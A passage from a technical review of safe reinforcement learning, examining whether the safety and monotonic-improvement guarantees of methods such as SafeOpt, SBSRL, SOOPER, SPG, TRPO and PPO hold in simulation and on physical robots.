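- The random disturbances to the machine's movements are Gaussian.
- The rough model's error has a norm of at most B, and the learner knows B.
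- At least one policy has an expected cost of at least Δ below the limit d in every model that B allows.
- The rough model and the kernel change smoothly, and the information available from new data grows slowly enough.

The last assumption matters only for finding a good policy. The first three are enough for safety.

The ideal policy has the highest return among those that meet the cost limit in every plausible model. There are infinitely many such models, so SBSRL draws a finite number at random. With enough draws, the chance that at least one stays within a small distance ζ of the real machine's behaviour everywhere is at least 1 − δ. Which one is unknown, so SBSRL requires the policy to meet the cost limit in all of them.

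A close model is still not exact. Over a trial of T steps, Vignola and colleagues bound the difference in expected cost by

ζ · √n · T² · C/σ

where n is the number of state variables, C is the highest possible cost of one step and σ is the standard deviation of the disturbances. The learner subtracts this amount from d, so a policy that meets the stricter limit in the close model also meets the original limit on the machine. The theorem guarantees that this holds for every policy run during training and for the final one, with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

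The number of models required can be enormous. If n = 4, T = 100, C = 1, σ = 0.1 and Δ = 1, then ζ must be below 0.000005. With B = 2, δ = 0.05 and a Gaussian process that starts with a standard deviation of 1, the formula requires more than 10²⁵ models, because a random model is very unlikely to be that accurate in all four variables. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer models were enough in practice, but the guarantee does not cover those smaller numbers.

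As data arrive, the learner adjusts the sampled models to fit its narrower confidence bands, so it can approve more policies. To keep the learner exploring, each new policy must pass through states where the total uncertainty is above a threshold. This requirement changes nothing if the policy with the best predicted return already meets it. Learning stops when no safe policy can meet the requirement. A second theorem guarantees that learning stops after a finite number of trials and that the final policy is within ε of the best one the learner could reach through a continuous series of safe policies.

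Vignola and colleagues note that their guarantee covers the expected cost, not each individual trial, and that someone has to reset the machine between trials. The version they ran on a remote-controlled race car uses neural networks instead of a Gaussian process, so the theorems do not cover it.

### Returning control to a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. A second policy learns to do better, and the cautious one takes over when the costs might exceed the limit.

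The proof assumes Gaussian disturbances and known Lipschitz constants for the machine's movements, the reward and the cost. It also assumes a known limit on the norm of the movements and a cautious policy that meets the cost limit in every model that is plausible at the start.

Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the remaining cost if the learner takes this action and the cautious policy chooses every later one. The learner acts if the total is below the limit, and otherwise the cautious policy acts. Suppose the limit is 1, the cost so far is 0.4 and discounting reduces future costs to 80% of their value. An action with a forecast cost of 0.5 gives a total of 0.4 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.8, so the learner may take it. An action with a forecast cost of 0.9 gives 1.12, so the cautious policy acts instead.

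This works because the program checks at every step that the remaining budget can cover the cautious policy's expected cost. The first theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, expected cost stays within the limit in every trial of the run.

The forecast has to be pessimistic enough to allow for model errors, so SOOPER adds a penalty at each step in proportion to the model's uncertainty. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, disturbances of 0.1, confidence bands of two standard deviations and costs of at most 1, the penalty in the theorem is 5,940 times the uncertainty. An uncertainty of 0.001 in the next state would add about 6 to the cost of a single step. At these settings, the cautious policy would stay in control until the model was extremely accurate.

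The learner trains inside the model, where a trial ends when the cautious policy would take over. The learner then receives a low estimate of the return that policy would earn from there, so it learns to avoid a takeover only when it can do better itself. The simulated task has no separate cost limit, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can train the policy. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration.

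SOOPER's second theorem bounds *regret*, the total amount by which returns during learning fall short of the best safe policy's. Over N trials, regret grows at most in proportion to Γ^(7/2) · √N, where Γ measures how much the data can reveal about the machine. If Γ stayed constant, running four times as many trials would halve the bound on the average shortfall per trial. If Γ grew as fast as N^(1/7), that bound would not shrink, but for common smooth kernels Γ grows much more slowly. Wendl and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods that explore without regard to reward and guarantee only the final policy, so returns during learning can be arbitrarily poor.

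### The smoothness bound that nobody knows

SafeOpt, SBSRL and SOOPER all require the user to supply a limit on the norm of the unknown function. Fiedler and colleagues argue that, in realistic cases, nobody currently knows how to derive this limit from what engineers know about a machine. The many known formulas for the norm require the function itself. The limit can't be tuned by trial and error either, because the trials have to be safe from the start.

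Their simulations show that SafeOpt can test unsafe settings when the limit is too low. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each, allowing a failure probability of 1%. When they set the limit to 2.5, 13.4% of runs on the worst function tested an unsafe setting, although the average over all functions was 0.9%. With bands of two standard deviations, the usual rule of thumb, 28.6% of runs on the worst function did. No runs tested an unsafe setting when the limit was set to the correct norm.

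Setting the limit too high is safe but can prevent learning. When Fiedler and colleagues set it to 20, twice the correct value, 68% of runs never began to explore, compared with 30% at the correct value. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) repeats the objection and concludes that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms of this type that depend on such a limit are safe in practice.

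Fiedler and colleagues instead base safety only on a Lipschitz constant Λ and a limit E on measurement noise. After measuring a score y, their algorithm, LoSBO, certifies every setting at distance x for which y − E − Λx is at least the safety threshold h. The proof takes one line, because the true score at the tested setting is at least y − E and can fall by at most Λx over that distance. The Gaussian process only suggests where to test, so a bad model can waste tests but cannot make them unsafe. In the simulations, LoSBO made no unsafe tests and found better settings on average than SafeOpt with the correct norm.

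However, Fiedler and colleagues calculated the Lipschitz constants from the functions themselves and added 10%, which nobody could do on a real machine. If the cart's learner used Λ = 2 instead of 6, its first test would certify θ = 1.45, where the score is −4.2, well below the floor. The noise limit, E, can also be a problem. If the end stops cap the penalty at 6.25, a single trial of the cart at θ = 1 can score anything from 0 to −6.25, so E would have to be about 4. The safe start is only 1 above the floor, so the learner could never leave it. Averaging more trials would not help, because it makes a very misleading average less likely but not impossible. LoSBO therefore suits machines whose scores hardly vary between trials.

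Others, such as *PACSBO* (2024), estimate the norm from data instead of requiring it in advance. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues deliberately overestimate the norm from data and prove that the resulting algorithm is safe. They argue that Lipschitz constants are about as hard to estimate as norms, while Murali and colleagues think Lipschitz constants can be more intuitive to estimate. Either way, the learner has to collect the data for the estimate safely. A few tests near the start also cannot reveal a sharp drop further away without another assumption about the function.

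For random policies, the learner can calculate a Lipschitz constant from the policy itself, as SPG does with its smoothness constant. It needs to know nothing about the machine except a limit on the reward. For the cart, multiplying the largest penalty by the average size of the score used in REINFORCE gives about 20, compared with the 6 used above, so the first certified distance would shrink from 0.15 to 0.045. The constant also grows quickly with the length of the trial. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and a Gaussian policy whose score has an average length of 1, it is 10,000. Returns cannot exceed 100, so a test could never certify settings more than 0.01 away.

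### Safe exploration and monotonic improvement

A learner that explores safely may deliberately run a worse policy. SafeOpt might test the cart at θ = 1.15, where J is −2.65, to learn whether larger values of θ are safe. This keeps the score above the floor but breaks monotonic improvement. SBSRL may also choose a policy with a lower return because that policy visits more uncertain states. SOOPER's regret bound limits the total shortfall from the best policy but does not limit each drop separately. A total shortfall of 100 over 100 trials could be 1 in every trial, or 100 in one trial and none in the rest.

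In return, these methods can get past some plateaus where SPG would stall. SafeOpt would keep testing outward and could find a better policy if it could reach one through safe settings. SBSRL and SOOPER also control a danger signal that the return may not include.

Proving monotonic improvement requires less knowledge of the machine than proving safe exploration. SPG needs no model, known norm or safe start, whereas safe exploration has no guarantee without a safe start. Even with one, SafeOpt, SBSRL and SOOPER lose their safety guarantees if the norm limit is too low, and the learner may get no warning before its first unsafe trial.

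## Simulation experiments on whether the guarantees hold and what they cost

Each proof covers only learners that meet its conditions, and few practical learners do. Simulation can show whether the return keeps rising when a learner meets the conditions only approximately, and how slowly it learns when it meets them strictly. Researchers can also stop a simulated run after any update and measure the policy's return over thousands of trials, which could take days on a robot.

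### SPG on the one-dimensional control task

Papini and colleagues tested SPG on the small control task from the batch-size example above. The policy started at θ = 0, where its mean action is zero. They set SPG's overall failure probability to 5% and had it check its batch after every 100 trials. They compared it with the 2017 algorithm, which chooses its steps and batches from the older bound, and with a version of SPG that takes steps twice as long, running each method five times. The expected return in this task has a formula, so they could plot its exact value for each policy instead of a noisy estimate.

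The return rose throughout training with all three methods. SPG reached a good policy in fewer trials than the 2017 algorithm, mainly because its steps were more than 100 times as long in most updates. The constants in the two bounds differ only about fivefold on this task, so most of the difference in step length must have another cause, probably that the older rule shortens its step when the estimate is noisy. SPG used smaller batches than the older rule early on and larger ones later. Doubling SPG's step size produced a good policy sooner, but the standard step size gave a higher return in the long run.

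These results are consistent with the theorem but are only a weak test of it. The 2017 algorithm also improved throughout, even though its proof does not cover steps along an estimated gradient. Papini and colleagues did not run an ordinary policy-gradient learner on this task, so we can't tell whether a less careful method would have got worse. Five runs without a drop are also compatible with a failure probability as high as 45% per run.

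The constants make it even less clear what the experiment tested. If R should have been 2, as suggested earlier, the batches were a quarter of the size the theorem requires, and the return rose anyway. The formula for the return also ignores the simulator's limits, which keep states and actions between −1 and 1. About 32% of the first policy's actions fall outside that range before clipping.

### SPG with a milestone constraint

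The team's other task was cart-pole, in which the learner balances a pole on a simulated cart by pushing the cart left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for each step until the pole falls, and a trial lasts at most 100 steps. The softmax policy initially chose each direction half the time. Papini and colleagues replaced monotonic improvement with the milestone constraint, allowed a failure probability of 20%, and tried λ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. For comparison, they also ran a learner that had the same step size, a fixed batch of 100 trials and no guarantee.

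Stricter constraints slowed learning, but no learner's return dropped significantly, including that of the learner with no guarantee. Papini and colleagues concluded that their settings were still too conservative. The step was apparently so short that even a poor gradient estimate did little harm, so the larger batches slowed learning without preventing any visible drop in return.

The paper is inconsistent about how strict the constraint was. Its description of the λ = 0.1 result gives the floor as 90% of the best return so far. But the definition in the main text and the analysis in the appendix require the new return to be at least λ times the best one, which makes the floor 10%. The definition fits the rest of the experiment better, because the paper treats λ = 0 as the learner without a guarantee. If λ = 0.1 meant a floor of 90%, λ = 0 would mean full monotonic improvement.

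With a floor of 10%, no policy could have broken the constraint. The discount factor was 0.9, so the return of a 100-step trial is just under 10 and the floor is below 1. Every trial earns 1 on its first step. Even at λ = 0.4, the floor is below 4, and a trial that lasts five steps scores 4.1. The pole starts nearly upright and takes more than five steps to fall. The experiment therefore measures how much the constraint slows learning, but provides no evidence that it prevents poor performance.

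### Whether TRPO and PPO stay in their trust regions

TRPO and PPO are far more widely used than SPG, and their link to a guarantee depends on keeping each new policy close to the old one. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured how much the policy changed while a simulated humanoid learned to walk. It compared TRPO, standard PPO, and PPO without the extra features in its usual code, such as rescaling rewards and reducing the step size during training.

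TRPO kept the average KL divergence within its limit of 0.07, as expected, since it checks this quantity directly. Both versions of PPO also kept the KL divergence low by that standard, although PPO has no KL limit. However, all three algorithms let some actions' probability ratios exceed 1.2, the threshold PPO uses for clipping. PPO's clipping therefore failed to limit the ratios as intended, whereas TRPO does not try to limit them. The results were nearly identical on trials that had not been used for the update.

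The extra features also changed how far the policy moved. With them, PPO's KL divergence peaked halfway through training and then fell, whereas it tended to rise throughout without them. Engstrom and colleagues compared the returns of five variants on three simulated robots, using at least 80 training runs for each figure.

| Method | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
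| PPO without extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with extras but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

Adding the extras raised the return by between 132 and 557, while switching between TRPO and PPO with the same extras never changed it by more than 242. PPO with the extras but no clipping beat PPO with clipping but no extras on all three robots. Much of PPO's success therefore seems to come from features that no improvement theorem covers.

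Tuning for return also took TRPO further from its theorem. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best settings and chose KL limits of 0.04 for the walker, 0.07 for the humanoid and 0.13 for the hopper. These are 16,000 to 52,000 times the limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ in the earlier worked example.

### What happens when PPO leaves its trust region

PPO's probability ratios can go much further out of bounds with deeper networks. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, trained policies with three and seven layers on six simulated control tasks, using five runs of each. They averaged how far the actions' probability ratios were from 1 in each batch and recorded the largest average during training. With three layers, PPO's largest average stayed below 0.23 in four tasks but reached 2,547 and 3,690 in the other two. With seven layers, it was between 113 and 4,019 in all six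 tasks, and the return was lower than with three layers in every task, falling from 5,323 to 1,003 in one.

Such large values mean that the policy had overfitted to the actions in its batch. For fresh actions from the old policy, the expected distance of the ratio from 1 is twice the total variation distance, so it can never exceed 2. An average in the thousands is possible only if the update made some of the sampled actions enormously more likely. The old batch is then very poor evidence of what the new policy will do.

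Xie and colleagues replaced clipping with a penalty. For an action with advantage A and probability ratio r, their method, SPO, maximises

rA − |A|(r − 1)²/(2ε)

where ε is the permitted distance from 1, usually 0.2. If A = 1, the objective peaks at r = 1.2. At r = 1.5 its slope is 1 − 0.5/0.2 = −1.5, so the next gradient step pushes the ratio back down. PPO's objective is flat there and exerts no pull.

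With SPO, the average distance stayed at or below 0.2 in every task, and with seven layers SPO had a higher return than PPO in all six. With three layers, PPO had the higher return in three tasks, and its ratios stayed close to 1 in all three. This suggests that the limit matters most when PPO would otherwise exceed it by a lot. The team did not adjust the other settings for the deeper networks, so PPO might have done better with a smaller step size. In tests on video games with a larger network, though, tightening PPO's clipping threshold to 0.1 did not keep its ratios close to 1.

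In their work on value estimation, Wang and colleagues concluded instead that there is no direct relationship between enforcing a trust region and performance. On the hopper, standard PPO made ten passes over each batch and consistently broke its ratio limit. PPO with one pass stayed within the limit, as did ordinary policy-gradient learning with a critic, but both had lower returns than standard PPO.

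However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trust region, because a single pass also gives the critic much less training. Wang and colleagues argue that the reduced training explains the lower returns. When they updated the critic 50 or more times per batch but the policy only once, ordinary policy-gradient learning matched PPO on three simulated robots and beat it on two others, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Its return rose consistently in all five tasks, whereas PPO's dropped after 2 million steps on the walker and the four-legged robot.

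The ordinary learner changed its policy once per batch and, on the hopper, stayed within the ratio limit without a rule to enforce it, so these results don't support large updates. Together, the two studies suggest that steady improvement needs both small policy changes and an accurate critic. This fits the theory, in which even a tiny step can be harmful if the critic is biased.

Limits on policy updates can also hold learning back. *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) reports nine runs of PPO on a simulated humanoid, each lasting 10 million steps. The return levelled off early while the probability ratios shrank towards 1 or below, so the policy was barely changing. The paper's alternative, which clips the square root of the ratio, kept improving. With a threshold of 0.2, however, this allows ratios from 0.64 to 1.44 instead of 0.8 to 1.2, so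 the looser limit may explain some of the gain.

Trivedi and colleagues also point out that a limit on average KL divergence can allow a few very large changes in probability. This may explain why Engstrom and colleagues found both a low average KL divergence and excessive probability ratios in the same runs.

### The spread of returns after one update

Trust-region measurements show how far a policy moved, but not how the move affected its return. Rahn et al. and Jabs et al. came closer to showing this effect by measuring the spread of returns after a single update.

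Jabs and colleagues tested a remedy from Rahn and colleagues, which samples possible updates and rejects those that too often lead to very low returns. Averaged over ten runs, it reduced PPO's standard deviation by about 20% on the walker, 16% on the four-legged robot and 12% on the hopper, but raised it by about 40% on the half-cheetah.

Their own remedy has the critic predict a range of returns instead of one number, and penalises predictions with extreme tails. It helped on the walker and hurt on the half-cheetah. It also cut the spread by about 75% on the hopper, but by only 27% on the four-legged robot. Their explanation is that PPO is unstable when its critic does not track the actual returns. They applied 10,000 updates on each robot and found a correlation between the critic's predictions and the actual returns of 0.74 for the half-cheetah and 0.20 for the walker. The hopper and the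 four-legged robot had almost the same correlation, 0.50 and 0.49, but benefited very differently, so critic accuracy cannot be the whole explanation.

The standard deviations measure how unpredictable PPO's updates are, but not how often they make the policy worse. If a policy scores 100 and its possible updates lead to scores from 100 to 3,000, the spread is huge but no update is harmful. If every update instead led to a score of 90, the spread would be zero even though every update broke monotonic improvement. To find out how often updates do harm, researchers would have to compare each result with the return before the update, as Sullivan and colleagues did at their cliff points.

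Rejecting bad updates in this way also requires trying them out first, as reward profiling does. Jabs and colleagues note that the computation this takes quickly becomes impractical in complex tasks.

### Breaking cost limits during training

Other simulations measure danger separately from the reward. OpenAI built *Safety Gym* (2019) to do this. It has 18 main tasks, and the simulator rearranges the objects at the start of every trial so that the learner cannot memorise a route.

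In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei consider monotonic improvement inadequate as a definition of safety because it mixes up how well the robot does its job with how safely it behaves. They recommend reporting the final policy's return, whether that policy meets the cost limit, and the *cost rate*. The cost rate is the average cost over the whole of training, including costs from policies the learner later abandoned.

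One study compared CPO with TRPO and PPO, testing the latter two both with and without adjustable penalties for cost. The versions without penalties showed that learning the task well does not automatically produce safe behaviour. To the researchers' surprise, CPO did poorly compared with the penalised versions, known as Lagrangian methods, although in CPO's original experiments it had stayed closer to its limit than a Lagrangian method. CPO's ranking evidently depends on the tasks and the code.

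*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) expands the benchmark and reports returns and costs for many algorithms on 40 navigation tasks and 6 tasks with speed limits. In some of these tasks, violations include touching a hazard, pushing it out of place, leaving a safe region and going too fast (*SB-TRPO*, 2025).

A final policy that meets its cost limit may have exceeded it many times during training. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, therefore measures the average overshoot during training as a fraction of the limit, so only a learner that never exceeds the limit scores zero. The run described earlier, which alternates between zero cost and twice the limit, does not exceed the limit on average, but its overshoot score is 0.5.

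On a simulated humanoid with a speed limit, every method except FOCOPS, a constrained policy-gradient method, exceeded the limit during training, although all of them met it at the end. P3O, a version of PPO with a penalty for breaking the limit, learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks. It also had the highest overshoot on seven of the eight, and on the humanoid it exceeded the limit by more than 100% on average. In these experiments, faster learning came with less safety during training, which the final results alone would not show.

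Violations tend to be worst at the start of training, before the policy has learned what is dangerous. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) tested a method that begins with a strict cost budget and adjusts it during training. On Safety Gym, this method had a lower cost rate than the methods it was compared with, but the paper describes an initial burst of violations as inevitable with this approach. A lower starting budget reduced the burst but did not eliminate it.

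Learning a model of the machine can help keep it within safety limits. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) plans with a learned model and adds a penalty where the model is uncertain. A simulated half-cheetah trained this way broke its speed limit in fewer than 2 of 100 training trials, while learners without a model broke it much more often. The penalty had to be large enough to prevent violations but small enough to allow learning. In a car-racing task with a cost limit of zero, the method reduced violations but could not avoid them, since any exploration initially broke the limit.

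Methods with a guarantee may also break safety limits while they learn. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for each of its tasks, but it also reports violations during training, which became much rarer in the later stages. Stricter safety requirements led to more violations, which made training take longer.

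Meeting a limit on average can leave many situations dangerous. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) used a Safety Gym task where the expected future cost was supposed to stay at or below 10. One learner met this limit on average but exceeded it in half of the states in its batch.

### What a simulator can and cannot measure

In simulation, researchers could directly count how many updates make a policy worse, but they rarely do. Of the experiments in this section, only SPG's one-dimensional test tracked the expected return through training, calculating it from a formula. Most of the others report final returns or curves averaged over several runs. An average can hide drops that matter to a robot's owner, who has only one run. If four runs gain 6 points in an update and a fifth loses 20, the average still rises by 0.8.

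Simulation also makes it easier to tune an algorithm. The results in the TRPO and PPO table above come from at least 1,200 training runs, and the team also searched for good settings. On a physical robot, such a search would mean running many badly tuned learners, the hazard the guarantees are meant to prevent. Simulated results therefore show how an algorithm behaves with good settings, which a robot may not have on its first run.

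Some of the proofs' assumptions are automatically true in a simulator. Every trial runs on an identical machine, the simulator resets it perfectly, and the dynamics stay the same however long training lasts. Simulated experiments can show whether the constants in a proof are overcautious, but not the effects of wear during a batch unless the simulator models wear.

Simulated costs may not reflect real damage. A simulated robot that brushes past a hazard may receive the same cost as one that hits it hard, and jerky movements that would damage a real motor incur no cost unless the designer includes them. People are even harder to simulate because they adapt to the machine, as prosthesis users do. Ray and colleagues expect this difficulty to push more training onto real systems, where violations cause real harm.

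## Experiments on physical robots

A few teams have run methods with a safety proof on small drones, a remote-controlled race car, a robot arm and a humanoid. The car, the arm and the drones in the earliest tests learned while they moved. In the most recent tests, a humanoid and a drone only ran policies that had finished learning in simulation. In every case the version run on the robot differed from the version in the proof, so a good result is better evidence for the practical method than for the theorem.

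### Tuning a quadrotor's controller with SafeOpt

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were the first to use SafeOpt to tune a controller automatically. They tuned the controller of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, starting from settings that were stable but flew poorly. Each test flew the real drone with new settings and scored the result. They supplied the form of the controller, the safe starting settings, a kernel and a minimum score, but no model of how the drone moves. They report that SafeOpt found good settings quickly, with no failures and no human help.

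Ordinary methods of this family learn most from settings far from the starting point, so they often try unstable controllers early. SafeOpt avoided this by testing only settings predicted to score above the minimum. Berkenkamp and colleagues reasoned that an unstable drone would score much lower than a stable one in a long enough test, so a controller that scored above the minimum was probably stable. A short test could miss a slow loss of control.

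SafeOpt's theorem needs a Lipschitz constant, but the team saw this as one more number to tune and left it out of their version. Their version certifies a setting if its predicted score, minus two standard deviations, is at least the minimum. With the cart's minimum of −3, a setting with a predicted score of −2.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 would pass, because the lower end of its band is −2.8. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the lower end would be −3.2 and the learner would not try the setting. To find tests that might enlarge the certified set, the program adds a hypothetical result at the top of a setting's band and checks whether any new setting would then pass.

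A band of two standard deviations is far narrower than the theorem's, which extended more than 200 standard deviations on each side in the earlier example. If the statistical model is right, a setting that only just passes has a 2.3% chance of scoring below the minimum. Over 20 such tests with independent errors, the chance of at least one unsafe test would be 37%. The real risk was probably lower, because many tests have more margin and errors at neighbouring settings are related. The flights show that the rule of thumb worked on this drone, but they did not test the theorem's own settings.

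Later work extended the method. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) allows several safety limits at once. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) deals with drones whose task or behaviour changes during tuning. In one experiment, a small Crazyflie drone flew a figure of eight while the program tuned its position controller. Partway through, the researchers changed the gains of a second controller, which sets the drone's tilt. They also used a band of two standard deviations. They ran 60 rounds of tests in simulation, but the drones' batteries limited them to fewer on hardware.

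### A race car that learned while driving

SOOPER and SBSRL, which both learn a model of the machine, have each trained a remote-controlled race car on the track. The car receives 60 steering and throttle commands a second and must reach a goal behind a row of tyres. Delays in the commands and in the camera system that tracks the car make its movements hard to predict. Collisions are weighted by the car's kinetic energy, so hitting a tyre at half the speed counts a quarter as much.

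Wendl and colleagues gave SOOPER a cautious policy that they had trained in a physics-based simulator of the car. SOOPER then learned on the real car in five separate runs. The average cost stayed within its limit throughout, and the final return was about twice that of the cautious policy. They repeated the experiment with a cautious policy trained on 25,000 steps of recorded driving, roughly ten minutes by their estimate. SOOPER again improved while its cost stayed within the limit. However, the simulator-trained policy had done the recorded driving, so this test also relied on the simulator.

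The tests on the car did not include a learner without SOOPER's takeover rule, so it is unknown how many collisions the rule prevented. The car's version also used neural networks in place of a Gaussian process, and the team chose the size of the penalty for uncertainty. In a simulated pole-balancing task, larger penalties kept the learner within the limit more reliably but lowered its returns. The proof assumes Gaussian disturbances, but this may matter less in practice, since SOOPER still met its limits in simulation when the team added random errors of up to a quarter of a full command to every action.

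Vignola and colleagues used the same set-up to test SBSRL in three runs of 75 trials each. They first collected 25,000 steps with a safe but mediocre policy and trained five neural networks on them to predict how the car moves. Every new policy had to meet the cost limit in the predictions of all five networks. The limit of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres but penalised hard collisions. SBSRL earned more reward than the initial policy, and the team reports that it stayed safe throughout.

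In this experiment, a second learner started with the same data and networks but had to meet the limit only according to the networks' average prediction. Its costs during training were higher, which suggests that checking every model made the car safer. But with three runs of each learner, chance alone would give all of SBSRL's runs lower costs than all of the other learner's runs in one case out of 20.

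The published curves also show averages over the three runs, which could hide a run that exceeded the cost limit of 15. Costs of 40, 0 and 0, for example, would appear as 13.3. The theorem required more than 10²⁵ models in the earlier example, far more than the five networks used here. In a simulated pole-balancing task, five networks were enough to keep the learner safe, and adding more increased the safety margin but slightly lowered the return.

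### An arm that pushed weighted cans

Shinde and colleagues tested Safe Stochastic Explorer on a robot arm that had to move a spatula across a table through a group of crisp cans. They filled the cans with different amounts of rock and packing foam, so that some would slide when pushed and others would tip. The arm moved in steps of 1 cm, and a camera measured how far each can tilted. During the task, the program learned to predict each can's tilt from the spatula's position relative to the can, and it moved the spatula only where it predicted that no can would tip too far.

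The program needed a safe starting area, suitable settings for its Gaussian processes and an estimate of how unpredictable the movements were. The team tried one layout with wide gaps between the cans and one with narrow gaps. In both, the arm reached the other side without tipping any can beyond the limit, while a simple program that headed straight for the goal knocked cans over.

That comparison shows that taking the cans into account helps. It does not show the benefit of allowing for random movement, which distinguishes the method from earlier ones, because the simple program ignored safety altogether. The evidence for that benefit comes from 55 simulated trials, in which a tilt of more than about 18 degrees counted as a violation. An earlier method that ignores randomness broke the limit in 51% of the trials. The new method broke it in 4% with one setting and in none with a more cautious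 one. If the real arm had a 4% violation rate, it would get through two trials without a violation 93% of the time, and at the earlier method's 51% rate it would do so 24% of the time.

The version for several objects also lacks the original method's guaranteed way back, because a can that moves may block the return route. It ignores collisions between cans. In the simulated trials, the program narrowed its confidence band by 1% whenever it ran out of places to go, down to a minimum of 1.45 standard deviations. At that width, a state that only just passes has about a 7% chance of being unsafe, if the model is right. Narrowing the band helps the arm finish its task, but it makes the program take more risk when it is stuck.

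### A humanoid and a drone that learned in simulation

Mestres and colleagues tested RSGF-RL on a Crazyflie drone and on the Unitree G1 humanoid, the most complex machine in this group. All the learning took place in simulation, so their result about staying near the limit throughout training applies only to simulated robots.

The amount of experience the policies needed explains this choice. The table lists the safety limits and how long one robot would take to collect the same number of steps without stopping.

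| Task | Safety limits | Time for one robot |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | Hips at least 0.67 m high; sideways lean at most 20°; forward or backward lean at most 29°; pressure centred within the area under the feet | 120 days |
| Humanoid squatting | Hips at least 0.4 m high | 137 days |
| Humanoid crawling | Hips and head at most 0.2 m high | 183 days |
| Drone flight | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and from the edge of the arena | 91 days |

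The drone had to fly to a target that moved every five seconds, while some obstacles drifted at random and others headed towards the drone. For every task, the team trained each method five times with different random seeds and recorded the share of ten-second trials with at least one violation. They designed the cost signal to allow violations in less than 10% of trials for the humanoid and less than 5% for the drone.

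When the humanoid learned to walk, RSGF-RL violated the limits far less often than PPO and eventually earned a similar reward. Unlike PPO, it also stayed within the height limits for squatting and crawling. PPO was at a disadvantage in these comparisons because its reward did not include the limits.

The squatting task had fairer comparisons. RSGF-RL was safer than CPO and earned more reward. It was also safer than PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty weight during training, and earned about the same reward. However, PPO with a fixed penalty matched RSGF-RL on safety and reward when the weight was right. Since the right weight varies widely between tasks and nobody knows it in advance, RSGF-RL's main advantage here is that it needs less tuning.

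In the drone task, PPO's reward penalized coming too close to obstacles, but PPO still sacrificed safety for a higher return. Increasing the penalties made training unstable, although Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped. They add that RSGF-RL's settings needed little tuning for the drone. But one of them, the number a that controls how quickly the policy may use up its safety margin, was 5,000 times as large for the drone as for the humanoid. An engineer with a different robot would probably have to search for a suitable value.

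The finished policies worked on both robots without further training. The humanoid performed its learned movements, and the drone stayed inside the arena and avoided obstacles, including two that approached it. The team had prepared the policies with domain randomisation, which varied friction, command delays and sensor errors. The theorem does not cover the transfer to a real machine, and the violation rates and comparisons with other methods come from simulation.

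### Where RSGF-RL's practice departs from its theorem

Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that neither the number of trials nor the step size met the theorems' conditions. Each update of the walking policy used as many time steps as 131 full trials. The connections between the network's hidden layers alone have about 41,000 parameters, and training took roughly 8,000 updates. With B = 1 and τ = 0.1, as in the earlier example, and a 5% chance of failure over all of training, the theorem requires about 200 million trials per update, 1.5 million times as many as the team used.

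The step size is harder to judge. The team cites a condition from their convergence theorem, but the safety theorem has a similar one. With their settings for the humanoid, a step of 0.5 meets the safety theorem's condition only if the cost's smoothness constant, L, is below 2. Nobody knows the true value of L for a humanoid. SPG's upper bound on L contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so that bound could not be used to certify such a step.

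The reward gradient estimate is biased because the program runs 20 small PPO updates on one batch and uses the total change in the parameters as the estimate. When the program substitutes the RSGF direction for that change, it halves the step up to four times to keep the average KL divergence at or below 0.08. After the fourth halving, it takes the step even if the divergence is still above 0.08. In the crawling task, the team also lowered the height limit from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training, although the theorem assumes a fixed limit.

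The team points out that the simulated robots were much safer than one would expect from the theorem. This is encouraging for engineers who want to use the method, but it also means that the theorem does not explain the results, so it is little help in predicting whether the method will work as well on another task.

### Whether each update improved the policy

None of these hardware experiments tested monotonic improvement, and neither SafeOpt nor the methods used on the race car guarantee it. SPG does, but it was tested in simulation. Berkenkamp and colleagues wrote that gradient methods typically improve the controller at every update, but the cliffs and collapses in later simulations make this risky to assume for neural networks.

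The race-car data also cannot show whether the policy ever got worse. In the SBSRL experiment, each policy drove one trial before the next one replaced it, so a run produced 75 scores from 75 different policies. A lower score on the next trial could come from a worse policy or just an unlucky trial. At the earlier figure of about 200 trials per policy, a proper comparison would take 15,000 trials per run.

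A smaller experiment would be practical. If a robot arm made ten updates and engineers ran each of the 11 policies 200 times, with ten-second trials and ten-second resets, the experiment would take about 12 hours, far less time than a single SPG batch. It would miss small losses, but it could show whether a method said to improve steadily ever makes a policy much worse on a real machine.

### What a test without failures can establish

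Most of these reports describe few or no failures, but how reassuring that is depends on the number of runs. If a robot fails in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is below 5% when p is greater than 1 − 0.05^(1/n), so after n runs without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below that value. For large n, this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is called the *rule of three*, and it is too pessimistic for a handful of runs.

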